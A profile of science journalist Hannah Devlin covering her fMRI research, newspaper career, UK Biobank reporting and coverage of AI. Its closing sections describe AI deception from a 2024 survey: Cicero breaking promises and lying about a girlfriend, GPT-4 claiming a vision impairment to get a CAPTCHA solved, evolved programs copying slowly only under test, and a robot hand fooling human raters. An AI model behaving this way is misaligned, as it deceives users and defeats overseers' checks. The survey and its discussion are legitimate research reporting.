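# Hannah Devlin: her career in science journalism and her reporting on artificial intelligence

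## Training in physics and brain imaging, and first journalism, to 2009

Hannah Devlin is a British science journalist. She has been a science correspondent at The Guardian since 2015 and was previously science editor of The Times. Artificial intelligence (AI) is one of many subjects she covers. She was a researcher before she worked for newspapers, with a doctorate in a method of measuring brain activity, and her later reporting includes AI that decodes language from brain scans. Her papers and explainers from Oxford give a fair idea of how she weighed evidence before she became a journalist.

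Devlin completed her first degree, in physics, at Imperial College London in 2004. She then went to Oxford for a DPhil, the university's name for a PhD, under Peter Jezzard, a specialist in the physics of brain scanning. Her entry in the University of Oxford's *Former Students and Post Docs* lists a Medical Research Council studentship from 2004 to 2007. Her 2008 thesis was titled "Physiological variability in functional magnetic resonance imaging". The Centre for Investigative Journalism's profile *Hannah Devlin* describes the doctorate as "biomedical imaging", while the RSA's profile, also titled *Hannah Devlin*, describes it as "brain imaging". Both terms fit the same degree, because functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) is a kind of brain imaging, which is itself a kind of biomedical imaging.

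### How fMRI works

fMRI infers brain activity from changes in blood oxygen. Devlin wrote an introduction to it for Oxford's website, with contributions from the Oxford researchers Stuart Clare and Irene Tracey, and the Open University's *How FMRI works* reuses much of the Oxford text almost word for word. Devlin, in *History of fMRI*, starts with the Italian scientist Angelo Mosso, who laid people on a delicately balanced table in the nineteenth century. Mosso's claim was that the head end sank as soon as they began to think or feel something. She puts the result down to "wishful thinking" but gives Mosso credit for the idea underneath it, that blood flow and neural activity go together. Confirmation that the brain regulates its own blood supply, region by region, had to wait for an experiment by Seymour Kety and Carl Schmidt in 1948. fMRI itself dates from the 1990s.

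An MRI scanner is a very strong magnet. A typical research machine has a field of 3 teslas, about 50,000 times as strong as the Earth's. Inside it, the nuclei of the hydrogen atoms in the body's water tend to line up with the field, and their tiny magnetic signals add up to a measurable one. The signal's strength depends on what surrounds the water, so an ordinary scan can be used to tell grey matter from white.

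fMRI relies on the blood in those surroundings. Neurons that become more active need more oxygen, which is carried by haemoglobin in red blood cells. Haemoglobin is diamagnetic (very slightly repelled by a magnet) when it carries oxygen, and paramagnetic (attracted by a magnet) when it has given up its oxygen. In its paramagnetic state, it disturbs the field nearby, which weakens the signal from the water around it. A change in blood oxygen therefore slightly changes the scan, an effect called the blood-oxygen-level-dependent (BOLD) signal.

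Blood in an active brain region ends up with more oxygen than before, which is a little surprising because busy neurons use oxygen. The oxygen level drops for a moment, but then the flow of fresh blood rises by more than the neurons need. The flow peaks about 6 seconds after the activity and then falls back, often dipping below where it started. The scanner therefore records a delayed and rather smeared trace of the neurons' activity.

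Devlin illustrates this with the simplest kind of experiment. A person lies in the scanner and watches a screen that alternates between 30 seconds of a picture and 30 seconds of darkness. The scanner tracks the signal in every voxel, the smallest unit of a three-dimensional image. The researcher predicts the signal for a part of the brain that responds to the picture. It should rise and fall with the screen, but blurred and delayed by the blood. Each voxel's actual signal is then compared with this expected curve, and the voxel gets a high score if the two match closely, a low score if they are unrelated, and a negative score if the signal does the opposite. Colouring in the scores produces the familiar picture of a brain with bright patches.

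The score depends heavily on the expected curve, as a simplified example shows. Suppose the score is a correlation, which runs from −1 for an exact opposite to +1 for a perfect match, and a voxel's signal switches on and off 6 seconds after the picture does (a real signal rises and falls gradually). In each 60-second cycle, the signal differs from the screen for 6 seconds after the picture appears and 6 seconds after it disappears, so their correlation is 1 − 2 × (12/60), or 0.6. Shifting the expected curve 6 seconds later raises the score to 1.

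A second person's blood vessels might respond more slowly, with a lag of 8 seconds. The person's signal would then be out of step with the 6-second curve for 4 seconds in every 60, and the score would drop to about 0.87, even if the neurons did exactly what the first person's did.

### Comparing one brain with another

The title of Devlin's thesis refers to this sort of problem. Breathing and heartbeat, as well as neural activity, make the BOLD signal fluctuate. Carbon dioxide widens the blood vessels, so holding one's breath also raises the signal. People's vessels respond differently, so if one volunteer's scan shows a stronger response than another's, it is impossible to tell from the scan alone whether the cause is busier neurons or more responsive blood vessels. While Devlin was a student, FMRIB, Oxford's fMRI centre, listed her subject as "fMRI Reproducibility".

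Her conference papers from those years, which are separate from the thesis, address parts of the problem. One of them, *An efficient method for obtaining subject-specific HRF estimates in event-related fMRI* (2006), deals with timing. The haemodynamic response function (HRF) is the curve that describes how blood responds to a brief burst of neural activity, and most studies used a single standard version for everybody. Measuring each person's own curve was possible but took extra time in the scanner. Devlin, J. T. Devlin and colleagues tried to obtain it without that extra time. Sixteen people in the scanner pressed a button to indicate whether a string of letters was an English word ("govern") or not ("xrftg"), in two runs twenty minutes apart. The team estimated each person's curve from one run and then used it to analyse the other.

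Measured activation was 24% higher on average than with the standard curve. Using separate runs was a sensible precaution, because a flexible curve will fit random noise in the data it came from, and that noise should not recur in the next run. The team dropped one person for moving too much. Of the remaining fifteen, three showed no improvement in the language area, and those three had moved their heads the most.

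A personal curve helps with the timing of the response but does little to explain why its size varies. To address this, researchers had proposed calibrating the response with carbon dioxide. The volunteer breathes air with added carbon dioxide, which raises blood flow with very little change in neural activity, and the researcher compares the response to a task with the response to the gas. The crudest version uses the ratio of the two. If one person's signal rises by 2% for a picture and 4% for the gas, and another's rises by 1% and 2%, the ratios are the same, so the difference between the two people probably lies in their blood vessels.

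The ratio is a fair comparison only if the BOLD signal comes from inside blood vessels and from the surrounding tissue in the same proportions for the picture and the gas. In *Intravascular vs. Extravascular Contributions to fMRI Signal Change for Visual Stimuli and Hypercapnia* (2008), Devlin, Rostrup and colleagues checked this in ten people, who watched a flashing checkerboard in one scanning session and breathed 4% carbon dioxide in another. They used diffusion weighting, a scanner setting that suppresses the signal from moving water, and so from flowing blood. Without it, the two responses were about the same size, 2.6% for the checkerboard and 2.8% for the gas. At the strongest weighting, the checkerboard response fell to 60% of its original size and the gas response to 75%.

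The mixtures may well differ, but the evidence was thin. The difference between the checkerboard and the gas was not statistically significant over the whole range of weightings, only for the first step up from no weighting. The team also tested whether the checkerboard had driven a bigger rise in blood flow by varying its brightness in one person, and found that this made little difference. Devlin and colleagues asked for more data and concluded only that it "may not be fully appropriate" to calibrate fMRI in this way.

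A more radical answer would be to stop relying on blood. In 2006 the French imaging researcher Denis Le Bihan and colleagues reported that very strong diffusion weighting gave a signal tied directly to the neurons. The proposed mechanism was that neurons swell slightly as they fire. This would be a major advance if correct, and the Oxford group set out to test it. Devlin was the third of eight authors on the resulting journal paper.

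Carbon dioxide changes blood flow but has little effect on neurons, so a signal that comes from neurons should not react to it. In the conference version, *Evidence for a vascular component in the diffusion FMRI signal* (2007), Miller, Bulte and colleagues gave seven people 4% carbon dioxide for a minute at a time, alternating with a minute of normal air. The signal changed in all seven, and the change grew as the weighting increased, the same pattern that Le Bihan's group had seen when people looked at pictures. In the full paper, *Evidence for a vascular contribution to diffusion FMRI at high b value* (2007), they also found no sign of the early response that was supposed to show that blood was not involved. They concluded that a large part of the signal came from blood vessels.

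In *How Vascular Effects Contribute to Heavily Diffusion-Weighted FMRI Signal* (2009), Le Bihan, Aso and colleagues still held that the diffusion response began steeply and ahead of the BOLD signal, and they offered a theory meant to reconcile the two sets of results. *Evaluating the dependence of ADC-fMRI on haemodynamics in breath-hold and resting-state conditions* (2025) describes taking scans at two strengths of diffusion weighting and using the ratio between them, so that much of the blood's contribution cancels out. When volunteers held their breath, the ratio barely followed their carbon dioxide levels. The individual diffusion signals still followed those levels, though less closely than BOLD did. On that evidence, the Oxford group was right to distrust the raw signal, but it may still be possible to measure brain activity without the influence of blood, as Le Bihan hoped.

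### Her answers to the critics

Devlin also wrote a page for Oxford that lists four common criticisms of fMRI and replies to each, with contributions from Clare and the neuroscientist Heidi Johansen-Berg. The page is rare first-hand evidence of how she judges research.

The complaint closest to Devlin's own work is that fMRI measures blood rather than neurons, so nobody can tell whether a difference between two people is neural or physiological. Devlin largely concedes this, but defends fMRI as an improvement on what psychologists had before. She says it is still "a causal step closer" to the brain than behaviour is, and more objective than a tick-box questionnaire. She adds that researchers have developed ways to calibrate an individual's response. She makes this sound more settled than it was, since her own 2008 paper had cast doubt on one of the main methods.

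Critics also point out that fMRI is slow. Neurons work on a timescale of milliseconds or less, while the blood response takes seconds, so fMRI cannot follow a thought as it unfolds, even though, as she notes, it can map activity down to about a millimetre at 7 teslas. She accepts this limit and proposes combining fMRI with electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity through the scalp and is fast but much less precise about location.

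Devlin also responds to the charge that fMRI is "modern day phrenology", after the nineteenth-century pseudo-science that read people's characters from the shape of their skulls. Critics worry that bright patches on a scan encourage people to assign each mental function to its own spot, when most of what the brain does depends on regions communicating with each other. Devlin answers that most researchers are trying to map which parts act together in different tasks. "Silly FMRI experiments" are not hard to find, she writes, citing one that showed men's amygdalas, which help to generate emotion, lighting up at the sight of Ferraris. She calls such work "merely poor use of a good tool".

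This is a reasonable answer to the word "phrenology", since a bad experiment doesn't discredit the scanner. It answers the worry about localisation less well, because a method that scores each voxel separately, as in her own example of the screen, lends itself to maps of isolated patches, whatever the researchers intend. Still, her standard that an experiment is "only as good as its hypothesis, design and interpretation" is useful for a future reporter, who could apply it to work like the Ferrari study, where the scanner was presumably not at fault.

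Her weakest reply concerns privacy. When asked who should have access to people's scans, she says that ethics committees approve a study only if it protects its participants. That covers university research, but later on the same page she mentions two North American companies that sell lie detection by fMRI and several more that use fMRI for marketing. She does not say who oversees them.

### Into journalism

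Devlin had been writing for newspapers for a while by the time she finished her thesis. In 2006 she won a media fellowship from the British Science Association, a charity that promotes public interest in science. The Association of British Science Writers' *Media Fellow Alumni* lists her at The Times, as one of ten fellows that year. The fellowships placed working scientists with a journalist for three to eight weeks, according to the Society for Endocrinology's *British Science Association Media Fellowships* (2009). They were meant to teach scientists how the media operate, and the scientists were apparently expected to return to the laboratory afterwards.

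Devlin kept writing, and in April 2007 she published an article on "clean" car exhausts that emit toxic gases. That summer she was a finalist for the Daily Telegraph's young science writers' prize. After Oxford she spent a year at Research Fortnight, a specialist publication on research funding and policy, before The Times gave her a permanent job in 2009. Her entry in the University of Oxford's list of Jezzard's eleven former doctoral students reads "now science writer, The Times". Of the other ten, eight went on to universities or health services, one to the scanner manufacturer Siemens and one to teach at a school in Exeter.

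## The Times, The Guardian and her main subjects, 2009 to 2026

Devlin spent about six years on the staff of The Times, apparently first as science correspondent and then as science editor. Imperial College London listed her as science correspondent in an undated notice for a panel with the science author Simon Singh, and the RSA listed her as science editor in another undated notice. Her promotion is harder to date because an online biography of her colleague Tom Whipple lists him as science editor from 2012 to 2024, and Devlin did not leave until 2015. The two may have overlapped, or the biography may include years when Whipple covered science under another title.

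Unlike a correspondent, an editor has a say in what the paper covers and who covers it, although science editors on British newspapers often keep reporting too. By 2014 Devlin was at least judging other people's story ideas in public. Bournemouth University's *Do you have a science news story worthy of appearing in Nature* (2014) invited students and scientists to pitch to her and two other judges, from Nature and her old employer Research Fortnight, at that June's UK Conference of Science Journalists.

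Vuelio, a company that tracks media appointments, noted her move to The Guardian on 5 February 2015. Her title changed from editor to correspondent, but such titles aren't directly comparable between newspapers.

Devlin talked about the change in April 2017 on Media Masters, an interview podcast. She explained why she had chosen journalism over academic biomedicine, discussed sexism in science, and compared writing with and without a paywall. She had worked under both, as The Times began charging for its website in 2010, while The Guardian's has stayed free to read. She also said that social media had fundamentally changed journalism.

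### Libel reform and women in science

In 2011 Devlin posed for the Geek Calendar, which supported the campaign to reform English libel law. She shared her page with four other science journalists, Roger Highfield, Nigel Hawkes, Mark Henderson and Ed Yong. The law worried science writers because anyone who questioned the evidence for a treatment could face a ruinously expensive court case. The British Chiropractic Association had sued Simon Singh over a 2008 article in The Guardian, and dropped the case only in 2010. Parliament changed the law with the Defamation Act 2013, which requires claimants to show serious harm and gives some protection to peer-reviewed statements in scientific journals.

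Her other public cause has been the position of women in science. In January 2011 she chaired a debate called "Women of science, do you know your place?", with the physicist Athene Donald, the plant biologist Ottoline Leyser and the psychologist Keith Laws. In August 2017 she and her colleague Alex Hern wrote "Why are there so few women in tech? The truth behind the Google memo", about a Google engineer's argument that biology partly explains the shortage. That October she wrote an opinion piece, "Why don't women win Nobel science prizes?", in a week when all nine new science laureates were men. In summer 2018 she reported on an academic who had written 270 online encyclopedia entries in a year to get female scientists noticed.

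### What she covers

A media directory lists and summarises 23 Guardian items under her name from April to August 2026, and the largest group is about reproduction and genetics. In May she reported on a man who had produced sperm from testicular tissue that doctors froze before his childhood chemotherapy. In June she covered a blood test in pregnancy that can detect thousands of genetic conditions from fragments of fetal DNA. The test could spare some women an invasive procedure such as amniocentesis, but it also finds genetic variants of unknown significance, which may cause needless alarm.

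The rest of the list covers a wide range of subjects. In August, Devlin wrote about S301, the fastest known star in the Milky Way, which orbits the black hole at the galaxy's centre every 8.7 years and reaches about 25,000 km per second, or 8% of the speed of light. A May story on human origins described a 59,000-year-old Neanderthal molar from Siberia with a hole in it. Researchers made matching grooves with a stone tool, which supports the idea that somebody had drilled out the decay. She also wrote about bumblebees that roll a ball into place to reach a reward, and about the Cambridge psychologist Simon Baron-Cohen's admission that his own label for autism, "extreme male brain", was unhelpful.

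Neuroscience, her old field, is a small part of this list, but she still writes about it. Live Forever Club, a website about longevity, also lists her story on an NHS trial of a brain implant that uses ultrasound to treat mood disorders.

The studies behind such stories vary a lot in strength. In April 2026 she reported one of the strongest, a ten-year trial of partial meniscectomy, an operation that trims torn cartilage in the knee. The trial compared it with sham surgery, in which surgeons simulate the operation but leave the cartilage alone. This comparison accounts for the improvement patients often feel because they expect it or because the knee would have recovered anyway. The real operation brought no benefit, and patients who had it ended up with poorer knee function and more osteoarthritis, but some orthopaedic organisations still endorse it.

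That same month she covered a possible new scan for endometriosis, a disease in which tissue like the lining of the womb grows elsewhere in the body. Doctors usually need surgery to confirm it. Oxford researchers injected a radioactive tracer, maraciclatide, that shows up where tissue is growing new blood vessels. The scans mostly agreed with what surgeons then found, and there were no false positives. This is promising, but the trial was small, so the lack of false positives is weak evidence that they are rare. A scan that wrongly flagged one healthy woman in five would still make no mistakes in a group of ten healthy women about 11% of the time (0.8 to the tenth power). The developer plans larger trials.

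Her July story that men's average testosterone had halved in 50 years is harder to judge. The researchers pooled six long-running studies from several countries and calculated a fall of 54% between 1972 and 2019, or about 1.6% a year. Six studies are not many for a claim about men in general, and some of the fall may come from changes in how laboratories measure testosterone. Some experts think obesity and diabetes are enough to explain the fall, while others suspect chemicals in household products. Devlin returned to the subject later that month in a feature, "'Spermageddon': is the world facing a male reproductive crisis?", in which she gave more room to the sceptics and warned that testosterone supplements can suppress sperm production.

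She also discussed the testosterone study on *Science Weekly*, The Guardian's science podcast. She was its presenter in 2017 and was still presenting in 2019, but the regular hosts are now Madeleine Finlay and the paper's science editor, Ian Sample. Devlin has been a guest on recent episodes, for instance to make predictions for 2026 and to discuss a study that divided brain development into five "eras", with the adult era starting only in the early 30s.

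Devlin won prizes for two stories, according to the Association of British Science Writers' *Award Winners 1966-2023*. "NHS data reveals 'scandal' of vaginal mesh removal rate", about implants that surgeons use to treat incontinence and prolapse, won the 2018 award for investigative journalism. "Scientists set to grow miniature brains using Neanderthal DNA" was news item of the year in 2019. She was also one of six people shortlisted for Science Journalist of the Year, according to the Society of Editors' *Shortlists announced for National Press Awards for 2017* (2018).

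### Reporting on how scientists behave

The mesh story relied on health service records rather than a new paper, and Devlin has taught other journalists about this more adversarial reporting. In July 2019 the Centre for Investigative Journalism listed her for a workshop, "Reporting on Academic Misconduct and the Business of Science", at its summer conference. According to the workshop's blurb, scientists have biases and conflicts of interest like anyone else, and "sometimes they do bad things that need exposing".

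Her clearest recent example concerns UK Biobank, a charity that holds health data on 500,000 British volunteers and shares it with approved researchers around the world. In April 2026 Devlin wrote "Private health records of half a million Britons offered for sale on Chinese website", and soon afterwards a second story about further listings. A minister had already announced the sale in Parliament, so the first story was not a scoop. In *Protecting health data at UK Biobank*, Rocher and Morley (2026) had already accused the charity of playing down earlier leaks. Their criticism appeared on 14 April, the same day an anonymous researcher told the charity about the sale.

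The fullest account is the oversight committee report that UK Biobank (2026) published in June. Staff searched Xianyu, a second-hand marketplace owned by the Chinese company Alibaba, and found more than 160 listings that mentioned the charity or similar projects. Most offered help with analysis, or statistics that were already public. Three appeared to offer individual volunteers' records. The first seller advertised data on all 500,000 volunteers, including coded diagnoses. UK Biobank posed as a buyer, obtained screenshots and traced the data to a project at the Second Xiangya Hospital in China. The project's leader said that a postgraduate had used a colleague's login. In another case, a temporary employee at Tongji Hospital had reportedly done much the same. UK Biobank traced a screenshot in the remaining listing to a Beijing hospital's project, but a dataset linked to that listing had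 gone to a project in Shanghai. Nobody has explained the mismatch.

This was not a hack, and UK Biobank asked news outlets that had called it one to correct their reports. Since 2024 most researchers have had to work on the charity's own online platform, which stopped them from downloading the original files. They could still download their results, because journals require those for publication, but nothing checked whether these files actually contained a table of volunteers' data. UK Biobank believes the sellers slightly altered the data and exported it as results.

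### What "de-identified" means

UK Biobank's main reassurance was that the records were "de-identified". It replaces names, addresses, exact dates of birth and NHS numbers with a code for each person. It also withholds rare occupations and doctors' free-text notes, blurs the faces in brain scans, and normally gives a person's location only to within a square kilometre. Each row still describes one person. The records included sex, month and year of birth, and details of lifestyle and social circumstances, according to The Record's *Medical data on 500000 Britons put on sale*.

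The privacy campaign medConfidential objected in *The latest Biobank Screwup (April 2026)* (2026) that de-identification only stops people from finding a stranger. Anyone who already knows a few facts about a volunteer could find that person's row and read the rest. Rough arithmetic supports this. The volunteers were aged 40 to 69 when they joined, so their birth dates span about 360 months. Splitting each month by sex gives 720 groups of roughly 700 people. If someone knows three more facts about a volunteer, each true of one person in ten and unrelated to the others, then on average fewer than one other person in the group would match. A friend or employer might easily know that much, though they would also need the data and a reason to think the person had taken part.

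UK Biobank responds that, as far as it knows, nobody in 14 years has identified a volunteer without that person's help. That is somewhat reassuring, but people who identify a volunteer for bad reasons are unlikely to report it. The oversight committee found a lack of "hard evidence and probabilistic rigour" on the subject and recommended outside research. It wanted the research to cover AI models because they might help match records with public information, and a model trained on the records might reproduce them.

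### How the government and UK Biobank replied

In *Minister of State statement to the House of Commons*, Murray (2026) called the sale "an unacceptable abuse" of the charity's data and of volunteers' trust. He told MPs on 23 April that the listings were gone and that Alibaba did not believe anyone had bought the data. At the government's request, UK Biobank closed its platform to all researchers. Nicola Byrne, the National Data Guardian, who advises on the use of confidential health information in England, was "profoundly concerned".

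In *A message to our participants*, UK Biobank's chief executive, Collins, apologised and promised an automatic check on everything that leaves the platform, to be ready around the end of 2026. In the June report, the date had moved to 2027. Staff could check files by hand sooner, but the charity estimated that this would take more than 80 full-time employees.

The committee criticised the charity for taking too long to tell its board and its volunteers. Many volunteers learned of the sale from the news, and the last letters went out two weeks after Murray's statement. By 22 May UK Biobank had confirmed only 158 withdrawals, about one for every 2,700 people it could contact, and another 109 people were undecided. Earlier press reports about Chinese researchers' use of the data had led to 166 withdrawals.

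medConfidential's *Biobank's assurances get broken yet again* dismissed the report as "neither comprehensive nor forensic". That is harsh on a 55-page document that admits several failures, but its independence was limited. The committee's chairman also chairs UK Biobank's audit committee, and its secretary was the charity's top lawyer, one of the executives it interviewed. Much of the report's information about the sellers comes from the Chinese hospitals, whose accounts the committee could not verify.

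Devlin's second story, "More private health records of UK Biobank volunteers appear on Chinese website", is harder to confirm than her first. It drew on remarks by the science minister, Patrick Vallance, who had warned that more listings might appear. In June UK Biobank still counted only three listings offering volunteers' records. It had also received a tip about a Chinese training company, but could not conclusively link the sample data to any project.

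Older copies of the data may be a bigger problem than the listings, because closing the platform does not remove them. Before 2024 researchers downloaded the data they needed, and about 700 institutions whose contracts have ended have never confirmed that they deleted it. Some researchers have also accidentally posted volunteers' data on GitHub, a website for sharing computer code, where anyone could copy it. Vallance told the House of Lords that UK Biobank was contacting all the institutions again to confirm deletion (Parallel Parliament, *UK Biobank Data*, 2026).

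## Reporting on artificial intelligence, 2015 to 2026

AI was among the first subjects Devlin covered at The Guardian. In February 2015, within weeks of joining, she reported on a program from DeepMind, a British company that Google had bought the year before for £400m. The program had learned to play 49 old arcade games, including Pong and Space Invaders. In *Game-playing software holds lessons for neuroscience*, Gibney (2015) described it as the first AI system to learn a variety of tasks from scratch with the same minimal starting information. It played more than half of the games about as well as a professional human player or better.

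DeepMind used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards, here the points in the game. For each possible move, the program estimated the points still to come, counting later points slightly less than immediate ones. Suppose moving left scores 1 point and leads to no more, while moving right scores nothing but leads to a position worth 10 points. With a 1% discount for the wait, moving right is worth 0.99 × 10, or 9.9 points, so the program should go right. Programmers don't have to write in that tactic, and over many games the program can find others they never considered. In the brick-breaking game Breakout, it learned to tunnel through one side of the wall so that the ball would bounce around behind it.

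Devlin's story reported DeepMind's hopes that the same approach might one day power self-driving cars, personal assistants and scientific research. Demis Hassabis, the company's founder, called the program "the very first baby step" towards a general learning system. She ended with Elon Musk's fears of an AI apocalypse and Google's assurance that any danger was decades away.

### Hinton and thought vectors

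On 21 May 2015 The Guardian published an interview with Geoffrey Hinton, "Google a step closer to developing machines with human-like intelligence". It is uncertain whether Devlin wrote it, because accounts in other outlets do not name the interviewer, but Hinton's ideas help to explain the systems she later reported on. Hinton, who had then been at Google for two years, is a pioneer of neural networks, programs that learn from examples and are loosely modelled on brain cells.

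According to Android Authority's *Google is on the brink of AI capable of natural conversation* (2015), Hinton described work on "thought vectors". A thought vector is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a sentence. Real ones are long, but three numbers are enough to show the idea. Suppose a network gives these vectors to three sentences:

- "The dog is ill": (3, 4, 0)
- "My puppy feels unwell": (4, 3, 0)
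- "The hot dog is cold": (0, 1, 5)

The distance between two vectors is the square root of the sum of the squared differences. The first two sentences are 1.4 apart, though they share no words. The first and third share three words but are 6.6 apart. A program that compares vectors would therefore correctly pair the first sentence with the second, rather than with the third as a program that compares words would. Google hoped to use this method in its translation service so that it would work from the meaning of a sentence as well as from a dictionary.

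The network adjusts these numbers itself as it learns from text, which is why Hinton told an audience at the Royal Society that computers would be able to learn meaning for themselves, as Computing reported. Hinton told an interviewer from the University of Edinburgh that he had argued since the early 1980s that words should be vectors of neural activity. This idea was still unfamiliar to many people who followed the field. Wright (2026) recalls having had the relationship between words and meaning "off by 180 degrees" until watching a 2018 lecture by Hinton.

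Hinton told The Guardian that thought vectors could give computers something like "common sense" within a decade, and that Google was close to algorithms capable of "logic, natural conversation and even flirtation". The decade ended in May 2025, and the forecast has held up well. Chatbots can hold natural conversations. On logic, Quanta Magazine's *What's up in Artificial intelligence* listed an October 2026 story on an AI proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of a famous conjecture about prime numbers. Human experts had already worked through the proof. Common sense is harder to judge because Hinton did not propose a test for it. The technique has also changed a little. Current language models keep a vector for each word or part of a word and adjust it to fit the context, instead of using one vector for a whole sentence.

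Hinton also expected people to become attached to such machines, much as the hero of the film *Her* falls in love with an AI assistant. The evidence on this is mixed. *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* found that AI was better than people at creating a feeling of closeness in emotional conversations, but only when participants thought it was human.

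Hinton left Google in 2023 and began to warn about AI. Asked on CNN how AI could kill people, he replied that a much smarter AI would be "very good at manipulation because it would have learned that from us". The study behind Devlin's most easily traced AI story opens with that exchange.

### The 2024 report on AI deception

In May 2024 Devlin reported on *AI Deception* (2023), a survey by Peter Park and colleagues that had circulated as a draft before the journal *Patterns* published it on 10 May. A notice from MIT News confirms that she wrote the report and quotes it. Devlin wrote that the researchers had found many cases of AI systems "double-crossing opponents, bluffing and pretending to be human". She also quoted Park, the first author and a postdoctoral researcher at MIT, who said the dangers would become "increasingly serious" as AI grew better at deceiving. Park's sentence also appears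 in Live Science's *'Master of deception'*, which drew on a prepared statement from him, so Devlin probably took the quotation from the press material rather than an interview.

Park and colleagues define deception as systematically inducing false beliefs in others in pursuit of something other than the truth. A chatbot that accidentally gets a date wrong does not qualify because the error is not systematic. Nor does a deepfake video, because a person is using the AI to deceive. They were interested in cases where the AI system had learned to deceive in training because it helped to win a game, please a user or finish a task.

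Park and colleagues' main example is Cicero, an AI system that Meta built to play Diplomacy, a board game in which players compete to take over Europe. Players spend much of their time negotiating alliances, which they are free to break. Cicero ranked in the top 10% of people who had played more than one game. Meta had trained it on a "truthful" subset of human games, and said that it was "largely honest and helpful" and would "never intentionally backstab" its allies. Park and colleagues checked these claims against the game transcripts.

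Playing as France in one game, Cicero agreed with Germany to move into the North Sea, then promised England that it would defend England if anybody else moved there. Once England believed this, Cicero told Germany that they were ready to attack. In another game, also as France, it agreed to a demilitarised zone with England and soon proposed to Germany that they attack England. As Austria, it broke a non-aggression agreement with Russia, and when the human player asked why, it replied that it had expected Russia to attack first. Once, after a fault took it offline for ten minutes, a player asked where it had been, and Cicero said it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

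These examples are not equally strong. Mike Lewis, one of Cicero's developers, had said Meta's claim meant that every message matched Cicero's plans at the time. A player can make an honest promise in one turn and find a better move in the next, which would explain the broken agreements with England and Russia. It does not explain the North Sea promise, which Cicero gave England after making its plan with Germany. The claim about a girlfriend is plainly false, but it may well be an imitation of the human chat in Cicero's training data rather than a tactic.

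Meta did not dispute the findings. Ahmed (2024), in *AI systems are already deceiving us — and that's a problem, experts warn*, quotes the company's statement to the news agency AFP that Cicero was "purely a research project" whose models had learned only to play Diplomacy, and reports that Meta had no plans to use the research in its products. Park and colleagues had anticipated this defence in their paper, arguing that methods from such research can spread to other products and that Meta could have studied cooperation with a game in which players have to cooperate.

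Park called Cicero a "master of deception", but *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) came to nearly the opposite conclusion about its skill at deceiving people. The researchers ran two dozen games between people and Cicero, with more than 200 hours of human play, and annotated the messages to separate talk about tactics from the rest. Cicero consistently outplayed the humans but had difficulty with deception and persuasion. It won more through strategy than communication, according to the USC Information Sciences Institute. Both teams can be right, since Cicero could have told lies that did little to help it win. The later study is better evidence about Cicero's skill at deception because the researchers looked at whole games instead of picking out incidents. It is weak evidence about newer language models, which are far better with words than a system from 2022.

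Most of the survey's other game-playing examples come from reinforcement learning, the method behind the DeepMind program that Devlin wrote about in 2015. AlphaStar, a later DeepMind system for the war game StarCraft II, beat 99.8% of active human players. It learned to send troops somewhere as a distraction. Pluribus, a poker program from Meta and Carnegie Mellon University, learned to bluff, which is the least worrying case because poker players expect bluffing. An earlier Meta system for bargaining learned to feign interest in items that had no value to it, so that it could later give them up as a "compromise". Its developers wrote that it had "learnt to deceive without any explicit human design".

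### GPT-4 and the CAPTCHA worker

The example that Devlin summarised as "pretending to be human" is more unsettling, because language models have no single game to win. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, the non-profit Alignment Research Center tested whether the model could manipulate people. The testers asked GPT-4 to hire someone to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep bots out. It contacted a worker through TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs. The worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot. GPT-4 replied that it was not, and that a vision impairment made the images hard for it to see. The worker then solved the puzzle.

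A person gave GPT-4 hints several times when it got stuck, as Park and colleagues acknowledge. But nobody suggested that it should lie, and it had concluded in its written reasoning that it needed an excuse. The incident is good evidence that GPT-4 could invent a lie to complete a task, although a single conversation can't show how often it would do so.

In another experiment in the survey, Thilo Hagendorff gave language models a story in which a burglar wants to steal the more expensive of two items and asks which room it is in. GPT-4 pointed the burglar to the wrong room 98.33% of the time, and weaker models did so less often. Most people would also mislead the burglar, and the experiment tests whether a model understands how to do that, not how often it misleads its users.

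### Organisms that played dead

In one case that involved no language, a researcher simulated evolution using small programs that copied themselves with random changes. To stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster, the researcher measured each variant's copying speed in a separate test environment and deleted the fast ones. The programs evolved to copy slowly in the test and quickly everywhere else. Park and colleagues compare this to Volkswagen, which programmed its diesel cars to reduce their emissions only during official tests.

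A variant that was fast everywhere was deleted, and one that was slow everywhere survived but left few copies. A variant that happened to be slow only under test conditions survived and left many, so its descendants took over. The comparison with Volkswagen is useful for the outcome but misleading about the cause, because Volkswagen's engineers knew what they were doing, while no program had to understand the test.

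Human approval can have a similar effect. OpenAI researchers trained a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball by having people watch videos of its attempts and choose the better ones. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the ball, so that it appeared to be holding the ball. People approved of this, and the training reinforced it. Developers also train chatbots on human approval, and a reviewer who cannot tell a good answer from one that only looks good will reward both.

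Park and colleagues collected cases in which AI systems had deceived someone, and did not take a representative sample of what AI systems do. A collection of ten lies would look the same whether they came from a thousand conversations or a billion, so the survey cannot show how likely a given chatbot is to deceive a given user. It does justify concern, because it shows that very different kinds of training can produce deception, even when developers are trying to avoid it, as Meta said it was.

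### Whether deception needs an intention

One philosophical objection is that a person who deceives you normally knows the truth and wants you to believe something else. If AI systems have no beliefs or wants, then the evolving programs were no more deceitful than a moth that looks like bark, and "deception" is only a figure of speech.

Park and colleagues first reply that their definition of deception does not require beliefs or goals. It requires that a system regularly cause false beliefs and that this pattern serve some outcome other than accuracy. Whether a chatbot intends to deceive makes little difference to someone who loses money because of its false statements.

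The paper then argues that some AI systems may have beliefs and goals after all. Functionalism, a leading theory in the philosophy of mind, defines a mental state by the role it plays, not by what it is made of. To believe something is, roughly, to be disposed to act in ways that would get you what you want if it were true. If the best explanation of Cicero's girlfriend message is that Cicero had the goal of winning and was building trust, many functionalists would count that as evidence of a real goal. Others would also require the right kind of internal representations, and the paper leaves that question open.

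Some researchers reject talk of AI deception altogether, because they think language models only play roles or are "stochastic parrots" that predict the next word without understanding it. Park and colleagues answer that a role can be deceptive, and that some predicted words leave people with false beliefs while others do not. On either view, researchers can observe and test for the difference.

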